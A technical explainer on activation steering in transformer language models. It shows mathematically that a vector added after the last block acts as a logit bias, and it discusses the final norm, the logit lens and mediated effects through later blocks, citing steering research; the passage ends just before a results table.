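# When steering a language model's late layers amounts to a bias on its output words

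## How a hidden state becomes a word, and where steering enters

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by adding a vector to the model's internal state while it runs, leaving the weights and the prompt unchanged. Researchers have used it to shift sentiment, reduce toxic output and raise the share of truthful answers. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) notes that it usually needs less data than fine-tuning (further training on new examples) and takes little compute to apply. The vector can be added at almost any depth of the network. Depth matters because the later the vector is added, the less computation remains.

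### From token to logits

These models are decoder-only transformers. They take in text as tokens (words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary) and output the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. Given the prompt "After the funeral she felt very", a tokenizer splits the text into tokens and replaces each with an ID number. An embedding matrix, which acts as a lookup table, then supplies a vector for each ID. In Llama 2-7B-Chat, the Meta chat model that Braun steered, the vector has 4,096 entries.

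Each position in the text then carries its own vector through a stack of blocks, 32 of them in that model. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. A block, or layer, consists of an attention sublayer followed by an MLP sublayer (a multilayer perceptron, which is a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately). Each sublayer reads a rescaled copy of the stream, computes something from it and adds the result back. If $h_0$ is the embedding and $h_\ell$ the stream after block $\ell$, then

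$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(h_{\ell-1}),$$

where $F_\ell$ stands for everything that block $\ell$ adds at that position. After the last block, $L$, the stream is the embedding plus the sum of all these additions. No block overwrites it. Whatever one sublayer adds stays there unless a later one adds its negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads do exactly that.

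Positions exchange information only in the attention sublayers. Each sublayer has several heads working in parallel, and each head multiplies the stream at every position by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update the stream at "very", a head compares the query there with the keys at "very" and all earlier positions. These comparisons produce weights that add up to one, which the head uses to average the corresponding values. It then maps the average back to the width of the stream and adds it to the stream at "very". This is how information about "funeral" can reach the position where the model chooses the next word.

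A position never attends to what comes after it, so the keys and values at "funeral" stay the same however the sentence continues. Text-generation software therefore computes them once and stores them in the KV cache, where every later position reads them. The computation at one position can affect later text through this cache or through the chosen token, which becomes the next input. If someone alters the stream at "funeral", the change can directly affect later positions only through the keys and values that subsequent blocks compute from the altered stream.

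After the last block come two more steps. The first is the final norm, which rescales the stream. Many current models, among them the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families, use RMSNorm:

$$\mathrm{norm}(h) = g \odot \frac{h}{\mathrm{rms}(h)}, \qquad \mathrm{rms}(h) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\textstyle\sum_i h_i^2}.$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in $h$, $g$ is a learned vector of gains, and $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Implementations add a tiny constant under the root to avoid division by zero. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the entries first and usually adds a learned offset at the end. Both methods remove the overall length of $h$, so only its direction affects the output.

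The second step is the unembedding, a matrix $W_U$ with one row $w_t$ for each token $t$ in the vocabulary. The token's score, its logit, is the dot product of that row with the normalised stream: $z_t = w_t \cdot \mathrm{norm}(h_L)$. The softmax turns the scores into probabilities,

$$p_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}},$$

and the software picks a token. It may take the most probable one every time, or draw at random according to the probabilities. It may also adjust them first: a low "temperature" sharpens the distribution, and "top-p" sampling discards the unlikely tail. The chosen token joins the text and the procedure starts again for the next position.

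### Changing a score by hand

Some text generators let the user intervene at the end of this process. OpenAI's API reference page *Create completion* describes a setting named logit_bias. The user lists token IDs, each with a number between −100 and 100, and the service adds that number to the token's logit before sampling. More generally, a logit bias adds an amount $b_t$ to the logit of each token $t$. This amount is the same in every context, and it is zero for tokens the user leaves alone.

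Suppose only three tokens can follow "she felt very", with logits of 2 for "tired", 1 for "sad" and 0 for "happy". The softmax gives them probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. Adding a bias of 2 to the logit for "sad" raises its probability to 71% and lowers "tired" to 26% and "happy" to 4%. "Tired" is still 7.4 times as likely as "happy", because the bias doesn't change either of their logits. In general, a bias of $b$ on a single token multiplies its odds (its probability divided by that of everything else) by $e^b$.

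A fixed addition to a token's logit therefore changes its probability by an amount that depends on where the probability starts. OpenAI's help article on the setting gives the example of a recipe site that wants the word "microwave" to appear. A bias of 1 often failed to produce it, 5 worked, and 10 brought it up too often. This fits the arithmetic, since a token that starts at one chance in a thousand goes to about 0.3% with a bias of 1, 13% with 5 and 96% with 10. If the same token starts at one in a billion, a bias of 5 leaves it negligible. Even this crude control produces output that varies with context, because the model's own scores still vary. The fact that a word appears mostly in suitable places therefore doesn't show, on its own, that the intervention was subtle.

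In another example from the same article, a bias against one word changed the whole continuation. The obvious word after "Once upon a" is "time". With "time" banned (two token IDs, since the word with a leading space is a separate token), the model continued with "midnight dreary", from Poe's *The Raven*, and went on quoting the poem. The ban affected later words because the model predicts each token from the text so far, including its own output.

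Not every model accepts logit_bias. According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, support for parameters differs between models, particularly the newer reasoning models, and Microsoft has listed logit_bias as unsupported by reasoning models on its Azure service. Anyone who runs an open-weights model, however, can add whatever bias they like to its logits directly.

### Making a steering vector

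Steering acts earlier, in the residual stream. It replaces $h_\ell$ at a chosen layer $\ell$ with $h_\ell + \alpha v$, where the steering vector $v$ has the same number of entries as the stream and the number $\alpha$ sets the strength.

The usual way to obtain $v$ is to collect two sets of prompts, one that shows the wanted behaviour and one that shows its opposite or its absence, and to subtract the average activations. With $N$ pairs of prompts $x_i^+$ and $x_i^-$,

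$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[h_\ell(x_i^+) - h_\ell(x_i^-)\right].$$

An early version of the method used a single pair, "Love" minus "Hate". Braun followed a later version, Contrastive Activation Addition, and averaged over 250 pairs per behaviour. For short-sightedness, one prompt offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week, as options A and B. Braun ran the model once with the impatient answer filled in and once with the patient one, and recorded the stream at the answer letter.

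Subtraction captures every difference between the two sets, including unwanted ones. In the example about money, the two prompts differ by a single letter, so their raw difference contains the difference between "A" and "B" as well as any difference between impatience and patience. Averaging over many questions should cancel much of the letter's effect, provided that the impatient answer is A about as often as B. Free-form prompts have the same problem. Braun's example pairs "I am happy today because it is sunny" with a sentence in which the speaker is not happy because it is raining. A vector from this pair alone would reflect the weather as well as the mood. It would also reflect something of the particular words, which matters a good deal for a vector that is supposed to represent an emotion.

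The first choice in steering is the layer, and most practitioners pick one in the middle of the network. Braun, following earlier work on the same model, used layer 13 of 32. A vector has much less effect when added far from the layer it came from, which suggests that the stream encodes things somewhat differently at different layers. Some researchers do steer late in the network. *Steering* (Loftus, Gandikota and Troitskii, 2024) describes work by Singh and colleagues that reduces toxicity by shifting the last hidden representation at each step of generation.

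Then there is the position. Contrastive Activation Addition puts the vector in at every position after the user's prompt, so that each newly generated token passes through the altered stream. Lucchetti and Guha, whose work on code models Loftus and colleagues also describe, added it only at the last token of the prompt, where the model was about to predict the type of a variable. (Some methods leave the stream alone and shift the outputs of selected attention heads instead.)

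The steering strength $\alpha$ is mostly chosen by trial and error. If it is too small, it has no visible effect, and if it is too large, it degrades the text. Braun suggests that this degradation may occur because a large shift takes the stream outside the range of states the later layers were trained on. The right strength may also vary between prompts, so a fixed $\alpha$ may not suit all of them.

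### Reading the stream before the end

The stream has the same width at every layer, so nothing prevents a researcher from applying the final norm and the unembedding to $h_\ell$ halfway up the stack. This is the logit lens. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, state precisely what it computes. The model's real logits come from $h_\ell$ plus everything that the remaining blocks add:

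$$z = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}\Big(h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} F_k(h_{k-1})\Big).$$

The lens sets the sum to zero. At the last layer the sum has no terms, so the reading is exact. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a paper on why telling a model to avoid a word can backfire, confirms this for every prompt it uses. At earlier layers, the accuracy of the reading depends on the assumption that $h_\ell$ is already in the form the output layer expects, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes in its review of the method.

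In early layers that assumption often fails. Belrose and colleagues got no interpretable predictions from GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. With BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top prediction in more than half the layers was often the input token, which is rarely a plausible next word. They also found that the lens systematically favours some tokens over others, and that the statistics of the stream drift from layer to layer. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) treats it as well established that early readings are unreliable. Its own early readings were mostly tokens outside the thousand most frequent. Nearly all of the vocabulary lies there, so a close to arbitrary choice would produce roughly the same result.

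A blank reading is therefore weak evidence that a layer holds nothing. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, the target word has a probability near zero in layers 0 to 21 of a 28-layer model, and the paper takes this to mean that the model has not yet "decided" on a token. It could equally mean that the lens cannot read those layers. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) gives some evidence for this second explanation. In Gemma-2-2B, a 26-layer model, the lens never ranked the right answer first in layers 0 to 15 for any of five kinds of question. Yet a small nonlinear network, trained to correct the stream before the unembedding, could continue sequences such as the days of the week with 91% accuracy from layer 5. Part of that success may come from the network's own training, because the same kind of network scored 100% on geography, where the model itself scores 60%.

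Belrose and colleagues propose a milder fix, the tuned lens, which learns one linear map and one offset per layer to translate the stream into the form the output layer uses. It predicts the model's final output much better than the plain lens does. Neither lens shows what the model does with the information, though. A token that ranks first at layer 10 may drop in rank at later layers, and information that later layers rely on may never appear as a top-ranked token, as *PatchLens* (2026) explains in an introduction for non-experts.

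Researchers also apply the lens to steering vectors to see which tokens each vector promotes. Suppose someone builds a vector from sad and cheerful prompts, and the lens lists "sad" as its top token. They add the vector to a model, and "sad" appears more often in the output. Someone else leaves the residual stream alone, gives "sad" a logit bias of 2, and gets much the same count. The steered model has different numbers in its residual stream, but their effect depends on which later layers, if any, process them before the unembedding. The similar counts therefore don't show whether steering did more to the model than raise the score of "sad".

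## A vector added after the last block

Only the final norm and the unembedding follow the last block, and both are simple enough that we can work out exactly what a steering vector added there does. If $h$ is the stream at the current position after the last block, steering replaces it with $h + \alpha v$.

### Without the final norm

The calculation is easiest if we leave the norm out at first. The logits are then $z = W_U h$, and because matrix multiplication is linear, the steered logits are

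$$z' = W_U(h + \alpha v) = z + \alpha W_U v.$$

The added term does not contain $h$, so it is the same for every prompt. Steering adds $\alpha b_t$ to the logit of token $t$, where $b_t = w_t \cdot v$ is the dot product of the token's row in the unembedding matrix with the steering vector. This is exactly a logit bias. Computing $b$ once and adding $\alpha b$ to the logits instead of steering would produce identical output.

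After the softmax, each token's old probability appears multiplied by its own factor, and the denominator brings the total back to one:

$$p'_t = \frac{p_t\, e^{\alpha b_t}}{\sum_s p_s\, e^{\alpha b_s}}.$$

For any two tokens the denominator cancels, which leaves

$$\log\frac{p'_t}{p'_s} = \log\frac{p_t}{p_s} + \alpha\,(b_t - b_s).$$

The log-odds between two tokens therefore shift by the same amount in every context. Only differences between biases matter, since adding the same constant to every logit, say 5, leaves the softmax output unchanged.

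If $v$ is a difference of average activations, then by linearity $W_U v$ is the model's average logits on the positive prompts minus its average logits on the negative ones. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) write this in terms of probabilities in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*. Up to a constant shared by all tokens, $b_t$ is the average of $\log p_t$ over the positive prompts minus its average over the negative prompts. Suppose "sad" typically has a probability of 4% after the sad prompts and 0.5% after the cheerful ones. Steering at $\alpha = 1$ then multiplies the probability of "sad" by eight, before renormalisation.

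A last-layer vector of this kind can only add back a contrast between next-word predictions, so its content depends on where in the prompt the researcher recorded them. In Braun's set-up, that position is the answer letter, A or B. After the last block, the state there determines what the model predicts will follow the letter, which could well be a closing bracket in both cases. A last-layer vector might then contain very little about impatience, even if a layer-13 vector contains a good deal.

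### With the norm

Real models rescale the stream before the unembedding. Let $r = \mathrm{rms}(h)$ and $r' = \mathrm{rms}(h + \alpha v)$ be the root mean squares before and after steering. RMSNorm now divides by $r'$ where it used to divide by $r$, so

$$z' = \frac{W_U\big(g \odot (h + \alpha v)\big)}{r'} = \frac{r}{r'}\,z + \frac{\alpha}{r'}\,b, \qquad b = W_U(g \odot v).$$

The bias $b$ now includes the learned gains $g$, which are the same in every context, so its proportions across tokens are still fixed. If the vector raises "sad" relative to "tired" twice as much as it raises "gloomy" relative to "tired", it does so in every context. But the size of the bias is divided by $r'$, so the same vector produces a smaller bias where the stream has a larger norm.

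The original logits also change, by the factor $r/r'$. This has the same effect as sampling at a temperature of $r'/r$. If the vector lengthens the stream, the distribution flattens, and if it shortens the stream, the distribution sharpens. For two tokens,

$$\log\frac{p'_t}{p'_s} = \frac{r}{r'}\log\frac{p_t}{p_s} + \frac{\alpha}{r'}\,(b_t - b_s).$$

The formula depends on context only through the original log-odds and the two lengths $r$ and $r'$. Given these, one could still compute the steered probabilities from the unsteered ones.

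A model with two dimensions and three tokens illustrates the difference. Let the rows of the unembedding be $A = (1, 0)$, $B = (0, 1)$ and $C = (-1, 0)$, and let all gains be 1. The steering vector is $v = (1, 0)$ with $\alpha = 1$, so the biases are 1 for A, 0 for B and −1 for C.

Take a context with $h = (1, 1)$. Here $r = 1$, and A and B have equal logits. Steering moves the stream to $(2, 1)$, where $r' = \sqrt{5/2} \approx 1.58$. The new logits are 1.26 for A and 0.63 for B, so the log-odds of A against B rise by 0.63. In a second context, $h = (1, 3)$, the stream moves to $(2, 3)$ and $r$ goes from 2.24 to 2.55. The logit of A minus that of B goes from −0.89 to −0.39, a rise of 0.50. Without the norm the rise would be exactly 1 in both contexts. The other pairs differ more:

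| Change in log-odds | No norm, either context | Norm, $h = (1,1)$ | Norm, $h = (1,3)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | +1.00 | +0.63 | +0.50 |
| A against C | +2.00 | +0.53 | +0.67 |
| B against C | +1.00 | −0.10 | +0.17 |

The sign changes in the bottom row. The vector favours B over C, but adding it in the first context reduces B's lead over C. The model already preferred B by 2 there, so rescaling by 0.63 lowers that preference by 0.74, and the bias adds back only 0.63. Someone who looked only at B and C could easily conclude that the vector means something different in the two contexts, although the arithmetic is the same in both.

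How much this matters in a real model depends mainly on how long the vector is compared with the stream. With $d$ entries,

$$r'^2 = r^2 + \frac{2\alpha\, h \cdot v}{d} + \alpha^2\,\mathrm{rms}(v)^2.$$

If $\alpha v$ is orthogonal to $h$ and has a tenth of its norm, $r'$ is only about 0.5% larger than $r$, so the temperature barely changes. The effect is then close to a plain logit bias, whose size varies between contexts only as much as the norm of the residual stream does. If $\alpha v$ is orthogonal to $h$ and has the same norm, the original logits shrink to 71% of their size.

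A vector that points the same way as $h$ has no effect, however long it is, because the norm removes length. Without the norm, it would make the model more confident.

LayerNorm gives nearly the same formula if one first subtracts the mean from both $h$ and $v$. Any learned offset adds the same amount to the logits with or without steering.

### Effects on later words

A vector added after the last block cannot change any stored key or value, because the blocks have already computed them all. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) similarly note that the last-layer steering vector they trained by reinforcement learning acts directly at the unembedding and leaves earlier hidden states unchanged.

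After the steered model has written fifty words, its KV cache is identical to the one the unsteered model would build from the same words. If someone then switches the vector off, the model continues exactly as if a person had typed the text. Steering affects later text only through the words already written and the bias that the vector applies again at each new step. Those effects can still be large, as when banning the word "time" led the model to recite Poe.

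Adding the vector at every position in the prompt has the same effect as adding it only at the last one, because the final state at an earlier position serves only to predict a word that is already in the prompt.

The bias acts on one word at a time, without accounting for which words could come later. Suppose that after "she" the model is equally likely to write "felt" or "walked", that "sad" follows "felt" half the time, and that "sad" never follows "walked". A vector adds 2 to the logit of "sad" and nothing to the other words. The model still writes "felt" half the time, but the probability of "sad" after "felt" rises from 50% to 88%. A method that instead multiplied the weight of every whole text containing "sad" by the same factor, e², would raise the probability of "felt" to 81%, because "sad" can only follow "felt". A vector added after the last block can make "felt" more likely only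 if it also adds more to the logit of "felt" than to that of "walked".

### Raising the strength

The norm-free formula also predicts the effects of increasing $\alpha$, some of which are less obvious than a steady rise in the favoured words. Taimeskhanov and colleagues derived these effects for a deliberately simple model, in which each context has its own freely trainable vector and a single matrix turns that vector into logits. The model has no attention, MLPs or norm, so steering it is the exact case described above.

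The data are equally simple. The vocabulary divides into separate groups of tokens, such as lower-case letters, capitals and Greek letters, and each group counts as a concept. Every context contains tokens from only one group. A token is more likely after a context from its own group than after a context from any other group, and the model has learned these probabilities perfectly. The authors acknowledge that real contexts mix concepts and that abstract concepts rarely correspond to a list of words.

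Under these assumptions, the probability of token $t$ changes with strength at the rate

$$\frac{dp'_t}{d\alpha} = p'_t\,(b_t - \bar b),$$

where $\bar b$ is the average bias over the vocabulary, weighted by the current steered probabilities. A token gains as long as its bias is above this average. But the average itself rises with $\alpha$, because probability keeps moving towards tokens with higher biases. Most tokens therefore rise to a peak and then fall. Only those with the very highest bias keep rising for good, and only those with the lowest fall throughout. Tokens outside the target concept reach their peak before tokens inside it.

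Suppose that "tired" has a probability of 70% and a bias of 0, "sad" has 25% and a bias of 2, and "bereft" has 5% and a bias of 3. At a steering strength of $\alpha = 1$, "sad" rises to 52%, close to its peak. It drops to 40% at $\alpha = 2$ and to 8% at $\alpha = 4$, where "bereft" reaches 92%. "Sad" would peak at a different strength in a context where "bereft" started with a higher probability. A fixed logit bias is therefore enough to produce a response that rises and then falls, or a best strength that differs between prompts.

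For a whole concept, the theory predicts that the total probability of the target group rises steadily with $\alpha$ along an S-shaped curve. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) derives a similar law, in which steering shifts the log-odds of a concept by an amount proportional to the steering strength. The derivation assumes that the model represents concepts as nearly perpendicular directions and that the log-odds are a linear function of the steered state. Neither assumption is necessary for two single tokens at the last layer without the norm.

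For a group of tokens, the proportionality is only approximate. In the example, the log-odds of "sad" or "bereft" against "tired" rise at first by 2.2 per unit of strength, and the slope approaches 3 as "bereft" becomes much more likely than "sad".

The last of the theorems concerns cost. Cross-entropy is the average of $-\log p$ for the words that actually come next, so lower is better. Near $\alpha = 0$ it increases by

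$$\tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2 \times (\text{average variance of the biases}),$$

where the variance in each context uses the model's own probabilities. There is no term proportional to $\alpha$, so steering in either direction makes predictions worse. Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering necessarily degrades overall performance. This depends on the assumption of perfect training, since a model that already matches its data has nothing to gain from any change. It also concerns prediction of the training text, which is not the same as success at a task: the last-layer vector of Sinii and colleagues, which mainly makes a model start its answer with "To", improves accuracy in mathematics.

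Taimeskhanov and colleagues then tested the predictions on eleven real models, from a one-layer GPT with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 8B, using twelve concepts, including joy, evil, lying and medicine. They built each concept's vector from 500 texts that another model, Gemma 3 12B, wrote to express the concept, and 500 other texts. Most of their main results come from middle layers, but they also steered early and late ones.

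The rise and fall of individual words appeared across models. Cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text was U-shaped around zero strength, as the theory predicts. The S-shaped curve for concepts held more often than not, and it was least reliable in early layers. Some exceptions came from the measurement. In the test that steered Gemma 3 1B towards evil, the judge model counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil, which produced a false early rise. A more careful instruction to the judge removed much of that rise.

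The simplified model predicts that the most probable tokens at high strength are those whose log-probability differs most between the two sets of texts. In the real models, this was true when the vector was added at the final layer, but generally not at intermediate layers. The curves had much the same shape at middle and final layers, so a rise and fall or an S-shaped curve is compatible with both a plain logit bias and something more elaborate. Which tokens become most probable is better evidence of what the later blocks did.

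### The limit of very large strength

With no norm, raising $\alpha$ without limit puts all the probability on the token with the highest bias. If several tokens tie, they share it in proportion to their original probabilities. The norm prevents this collapse. As $\alpha$ grows, $h$ becomes negligible next to $\alpha v$, and the direction of the sum approaches the direction of $v$:

$$z' \;\to\; W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(v) = \frac{b}{\mathrm{rms}(v)}.$$

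The right-hand side is the logit lens applied to the steering vector, and it depends on neither the prompt nor the strength. In the three-token model, the limiting logits are 1.41 for A, 0 for B and −1.41 for C, which give A a probability of 77%. At a strength of 10, A is already at 75% in the first context and 70% in the second. More strength brings the probabilities in the two contexts closer together, but it will not raise A above 77% in either.

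Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that this limit holds wherever in the network the vector is added, provided it is added at every position. Each later sublayer reads a normalised copy of the stream, so its output stays within fixed bounds while $\alpha v$ keeps growing, and $\alpha v$ eventually outweighs everything the later blocks can add. This explains why cross-entropy levelled off at high strength in their experiments on real models, which the simplified model does not reproduce. Without a norm, cross-entropy would keep rising roughly in proportion to $\alpha$.

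They also list words that were among the ten most likely at a strength of 200. For joy these included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter", and for coding "robot" and "widget". At such a strength, the list mostly depends on the vector and the unembedding. It is little evidence of how the vector would affect the model's output at a strength where the prompt still has some influence.

### Which biases a vector can produce

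Every vector added after the last block gives a logit bias, up to the rescaling by the norm, but most logit biases do not correspond to any such vector. In GPT-2 Small, a bias has 50,257 numbers, one per token, while a steering vector has only 768, one per entry of the residual stream. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) states as a theorem that a model's logits lie in a space with no more dimensions than the stream has. The biases $W_U(g \odot v)$ lie in the same space.

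Someone who uses the logit_bias setting can raise "sad" by 2 and leave every other word alone. A steering vector has only 768 numbers to adjust, so it generally can't do this while giving all 50,256 other tokens the same bias. Two dimensions are enough to set any differences between three tokens, so the three-token model needs a fourth token, $D = (0, -1)$, to show the problem. The biases of A and C then always sum to zero, and so do those of B and D, so no vector can raise A by the same amount relative to each of the other three. In a real vocabulary, a vector that raises "sad" will also raise other words to the extent that their unembedding rows point in a similar direction. Related words can therefore rise together because of the geometry of the unembedding, without any later computation.

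*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) shows that a final norm followed by a linear map confines a model's logits to the surface of a high-dimensional ellipse. Steering at any depth leaves the logits on this surface because the norm is applied afterwards, but adding a fixed bias to the finished logits will generally move them off it. So even a vector added after the last block is not exactly a logit bias, though the difference amounts to the rescaling already described.

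At the other extreme, the unembedding maps the added vector to a $b$ that is nearly the same for every token. The second term of the formula is then roughly constant, so $z' \approx (r/r')\,z$ up to a constant. This changes the model's confidence but not the ranking of the words. The small example shows this if the stream has a third entry whose weight is zero in every row of the unembedding. Adding 4 to that entry when $h = (1, 3, 0)$ leaves B ahead of A, but lowers its odds from 3 to 1 to about 2 to 1.

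Trained models appear to use this mechanism themselves. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies individual neurons in the last MLP. Each neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream just before the final norm, so it is in effect a last-layer steering vector whose strength depends on the context. In GPT-2 Small, some of these neurons, known as entropy neurons, have large output weights but barely affect the logits directly.

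To find out how entropy neurons work, Stolfo and colleagues fixed one neuron at a time at its average activation and measured the change in the model's loss, once with the final norm operating as usual and once with its scale frozen at the original value. The two results were about the same for 100 randomly chosen neurons but differed considerably for six entropy neurons. In some cases, only a small fraction of the effect remained with the scale frozen, so most of it had come from changes in the scale.

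"Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models" uses a singular value decomposition to split the unembedding into perpendicular directions, ranked by how strongly the unembedding amplifies each one. In GPT-2 Small, the amplification drops close to zero for roughly the last dozen of the 768 directions. The entropy neurons write almost exclusively to these directions, which the paper calls an effective null space. The paper also reports such neurons in other model families, including Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B.

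Later work supports the role of the norm. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that replacing LayerNorm with a linear operation in GPT-2 Medium completely disables these neurons. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) also identifies entropy neurons in Phi-1.5 and Llama-3-8B. In Llama-3-8B, their output weights are smaller than those of other neurons, so large weights don't reliably identify them.

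The term "null space" can mislead, however. According to *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026), the least amplified directions matter more for prediction than their low amplification suggests. Amplification measures how widely the tokens' rows spread along a direction, counting every token equally. A direction that separates only a handful of very common words could rank near the bottom and still affect which of them comes next. Low overall amplification is therefore not enough to show that a steering vector changes only confidence. Showing that requires computing the vector's biases on the words that are likely in the context.

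## When blocks remain between the vector and the output

A steering vector added just before the last block still biases the logits. Blocks only add to the residual stream, so $\alpha v$ reaches the final norm unchanged and acts there as if it had been added at that point. This is the direct effect. But the last block now also takes the altered stream as input, so what it adds may change. That change is the mediated effect. Apart from the norm's rescaling, the direct effect is a logit bias at whatever depth the vector is added, so anything more complex must come from the mediated effect.

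### The routes through one block

Let $h$ be the stream that enters the last block at the current position. The attention sublayer adds $A(h)$ to give $u$, and the MLP then adds $M(u)$:

$$u = h + A(h), \qquad h_L = u + M(u).$$

Both functions include the norm at the sublayer's entrance, and $A$ also depends on the keys and values at earlier positions. With the vector added to $h$, the final state becomes

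$$h_L' = h_L + \alpha v + \Delta A + \Delta M,$$

where $\Delta A$ and $\Delta M$ are the changes in what the two sublayers add. The MLP reads the stream after attention has written to it, so $\Delta M$ includes its response to $\Delta A$ as well as its response to the vector.

A single MLP neuron is enough to make the steering vector's effect depend on context. In a simplified example without norms, a neuron outputs zero when its input is negative and passes the input on when it is positive. Each unit of output adds 2 to the logit of "sad". The steering vector raises the neuron's input by 1 and also adds 1 to the logit directly. If the input was −3, the neuron's output stays at zero and the logit rises by only 1. If the input was −0.5, the output rises from 0 to 0.5 and the logit rises by 2. If the input was 2, the output rises by 1 and the logit rises by 3. The neurons in Llama and Qwen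 models are smoother and have a second input that acts as a gate, but their response to the same steering vector also depends on context.

A mediated effect can also be constant. If the neuron is already on in every context, the logit for "sad" rises by 3 everywhere, which is a plain logit bias even though two-thirds of the increase came through the MLP.

The vector can change attention at the current position by altering the query, which changes how much weight each earlier position gets. It also alters the position's own key and value, which matter because a position also attends to itself. If the vector is added at earlier positions too, their keys and values also change.

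A vector added before the last block changes entries in the KV cache, unlike one added after it. If someone switches the vector off partway through a text, later positions still attend to the changed entries.

Sometimes a steering vector can affect the output only through the cache. *Line of Sight* (2025) steers models that take images as well as text, and adds the vectors only at the image tokens. The answer comes at later positions, so the vector has no direct effect on it. Vectors of the same size had less effect in deeper layers. *Line of Sight* suggests this is because the model stops using the image tokens late in the forward pass. An ablation supports this explanation. Setting the residual stream to zero at all image tokens was catastrophic in early layers but had a negligible effect on coherence after layer 12. A vector added at the image tokens just before the output would therefore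 have almost no effect, whereas a vector added that late in ordinary text steering keeps its direct effect.

### Separating the two effects

Two changes to ordinary steering separate the direct effect from the mediated one. The vector can be added only after the remaining blocks, so that they never read it, or it can be added early and subtracted again just before the final norm. With $m = \Delta A + \Delta M$, the possible runs are:

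| Run | Do the blocks read the vector? | Final state |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | no | $h_L$ |
| Add after the remaining blocks | no | $h_L + \alpha v$ |
| Add early, subtract at the end | yes | $h_L + m$ |
| Ordinary steering | yes | $h_L + \alpha v + m$ |

Adding the vector late isolates the direct effect. Subtracting it at the end of a steered run leaves the mediated effect, and the difference between this result and ordinary steering is the direct effect. Without the final norm, both methods would give the same direct effect on the logits.

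With the norm, the direct effect depends on whether we measure it by adding the vector late or by subtracting it. Suppose the three-token model from the previous section has $h_L = (1, 1)$ and $\alpha v = (1, 0)$, and the blocks respond by adding another $(1, 0)$. Either addition alone raises the log-odds of A against C by 0.53. Both together raise them by only 0.68, because the norm divides the longer stream by a larger number. The direct effect is therefore 0.53 if we add the vector late, but only 0.15 if we subtract it when both additions are present. The two measurements agree if we hold the norm's scale at a single value in all four runs, much as Stolfo and colleagues did for their entropy neurons, but the size of each part then depends on which run supplied the scale.

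Later layers may also compensate for the vector. Elhage and colleagues noticed that some neurons and heads seem to erase what earlier ones wrote. Suppose that the direct effect raises "sad" by 3 and the remaining blocks respond by lowering it by 2. The total is +1, so the direct effect accounts for 300% of it and the mediated effect for −200%. The two effects still add up to the total before the norm, but the percentages are no longer very informative, and adding the vector late would overstate its effect in ordinary steering.

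The split also varies with strength. In the large-strength limit that Taimeskhanov and colleagues derived, nearly all of the effect is direct, even for a vector added in the first layer.

The block at which the vector is subtracted also matters. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) studied function vectors, which come from worked examples of a task and make a model perform it. In their main experiments, they added the vectors early, at block 7 in a Qwen model and block 8 in a Llama model. When they subtracted a vector again at a later block, its effect on the task survived only if the subtraction came late, at blocks 22–24 in Qwen and 18–25 in Llama. An effect that survives the subtraction must be mediated by the blocks in between, which have already written what the output depends on. The failures after earlier subtractions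 are harder to interpret, because subtracting the vector partway also removes it from the input to every later block, whereas a subtraction after the last block removes only the direct effect.

All of this applies most cleanly to logits on a fixed text. When a model generates freely, the runs soon contain different words, and the final accuracy score can't be neatly divided into parts. This limits the most detailed experiments on the question, which measure accuracy in mathematics.

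### Training a vector at one layer

These experiments grew out of *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2025), which froze all of a model's weights and trained only one steering vector per layer. The training used reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct answer that the model put in a box. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 66.0% to 87.2%, the same score as with full training. On the harder MATH problems, Qwen-2.5-1.5B rose from 1.5% to 51.4%, compared with 44.5% after full training. Part of that gain probably came from learning to use the box. In other cases the vectors fell five or six points short of full training.

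The paper takes the results as support for the view that reinforcement learning mostly amplifies skills the model already has. It also applies the logit lens to the vectors from the Llama model trained on GSM8K. At layer 30 of 32, the favoured words were connectors such as "because" and "therefore". At layer 2 they were programming terms and the names of people and places, which the paper tentatively links to the structure of formal notation and to the characters in word problems. But the lens shows only a steering vector's direct effect. With some thirty blocks after it, the layer-2 vector may have most of its effect indirectly, and the paper acknowledges that later computation may modify the signal.

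Training all the vectors together also made it unclear what each one did. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii and colleagues therefore trained a single vector at one layer, and repeated this for every layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They started each vector at zero and added it to the layer's output at every position. At each training step, the model wrote 16 solutions to each of 128 problems from DeepScaleR, a mathematics dataset, and an automatic checker marked the solutions.

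They then scored the models on six mathematics benchmarks: AIME 2024 and 2025, AMC 2023, MATH-500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench. The main results sample each word at a temperature of 1, as in training. They also tested the same vectors with greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most probable word. The average scores, in per cent, were:

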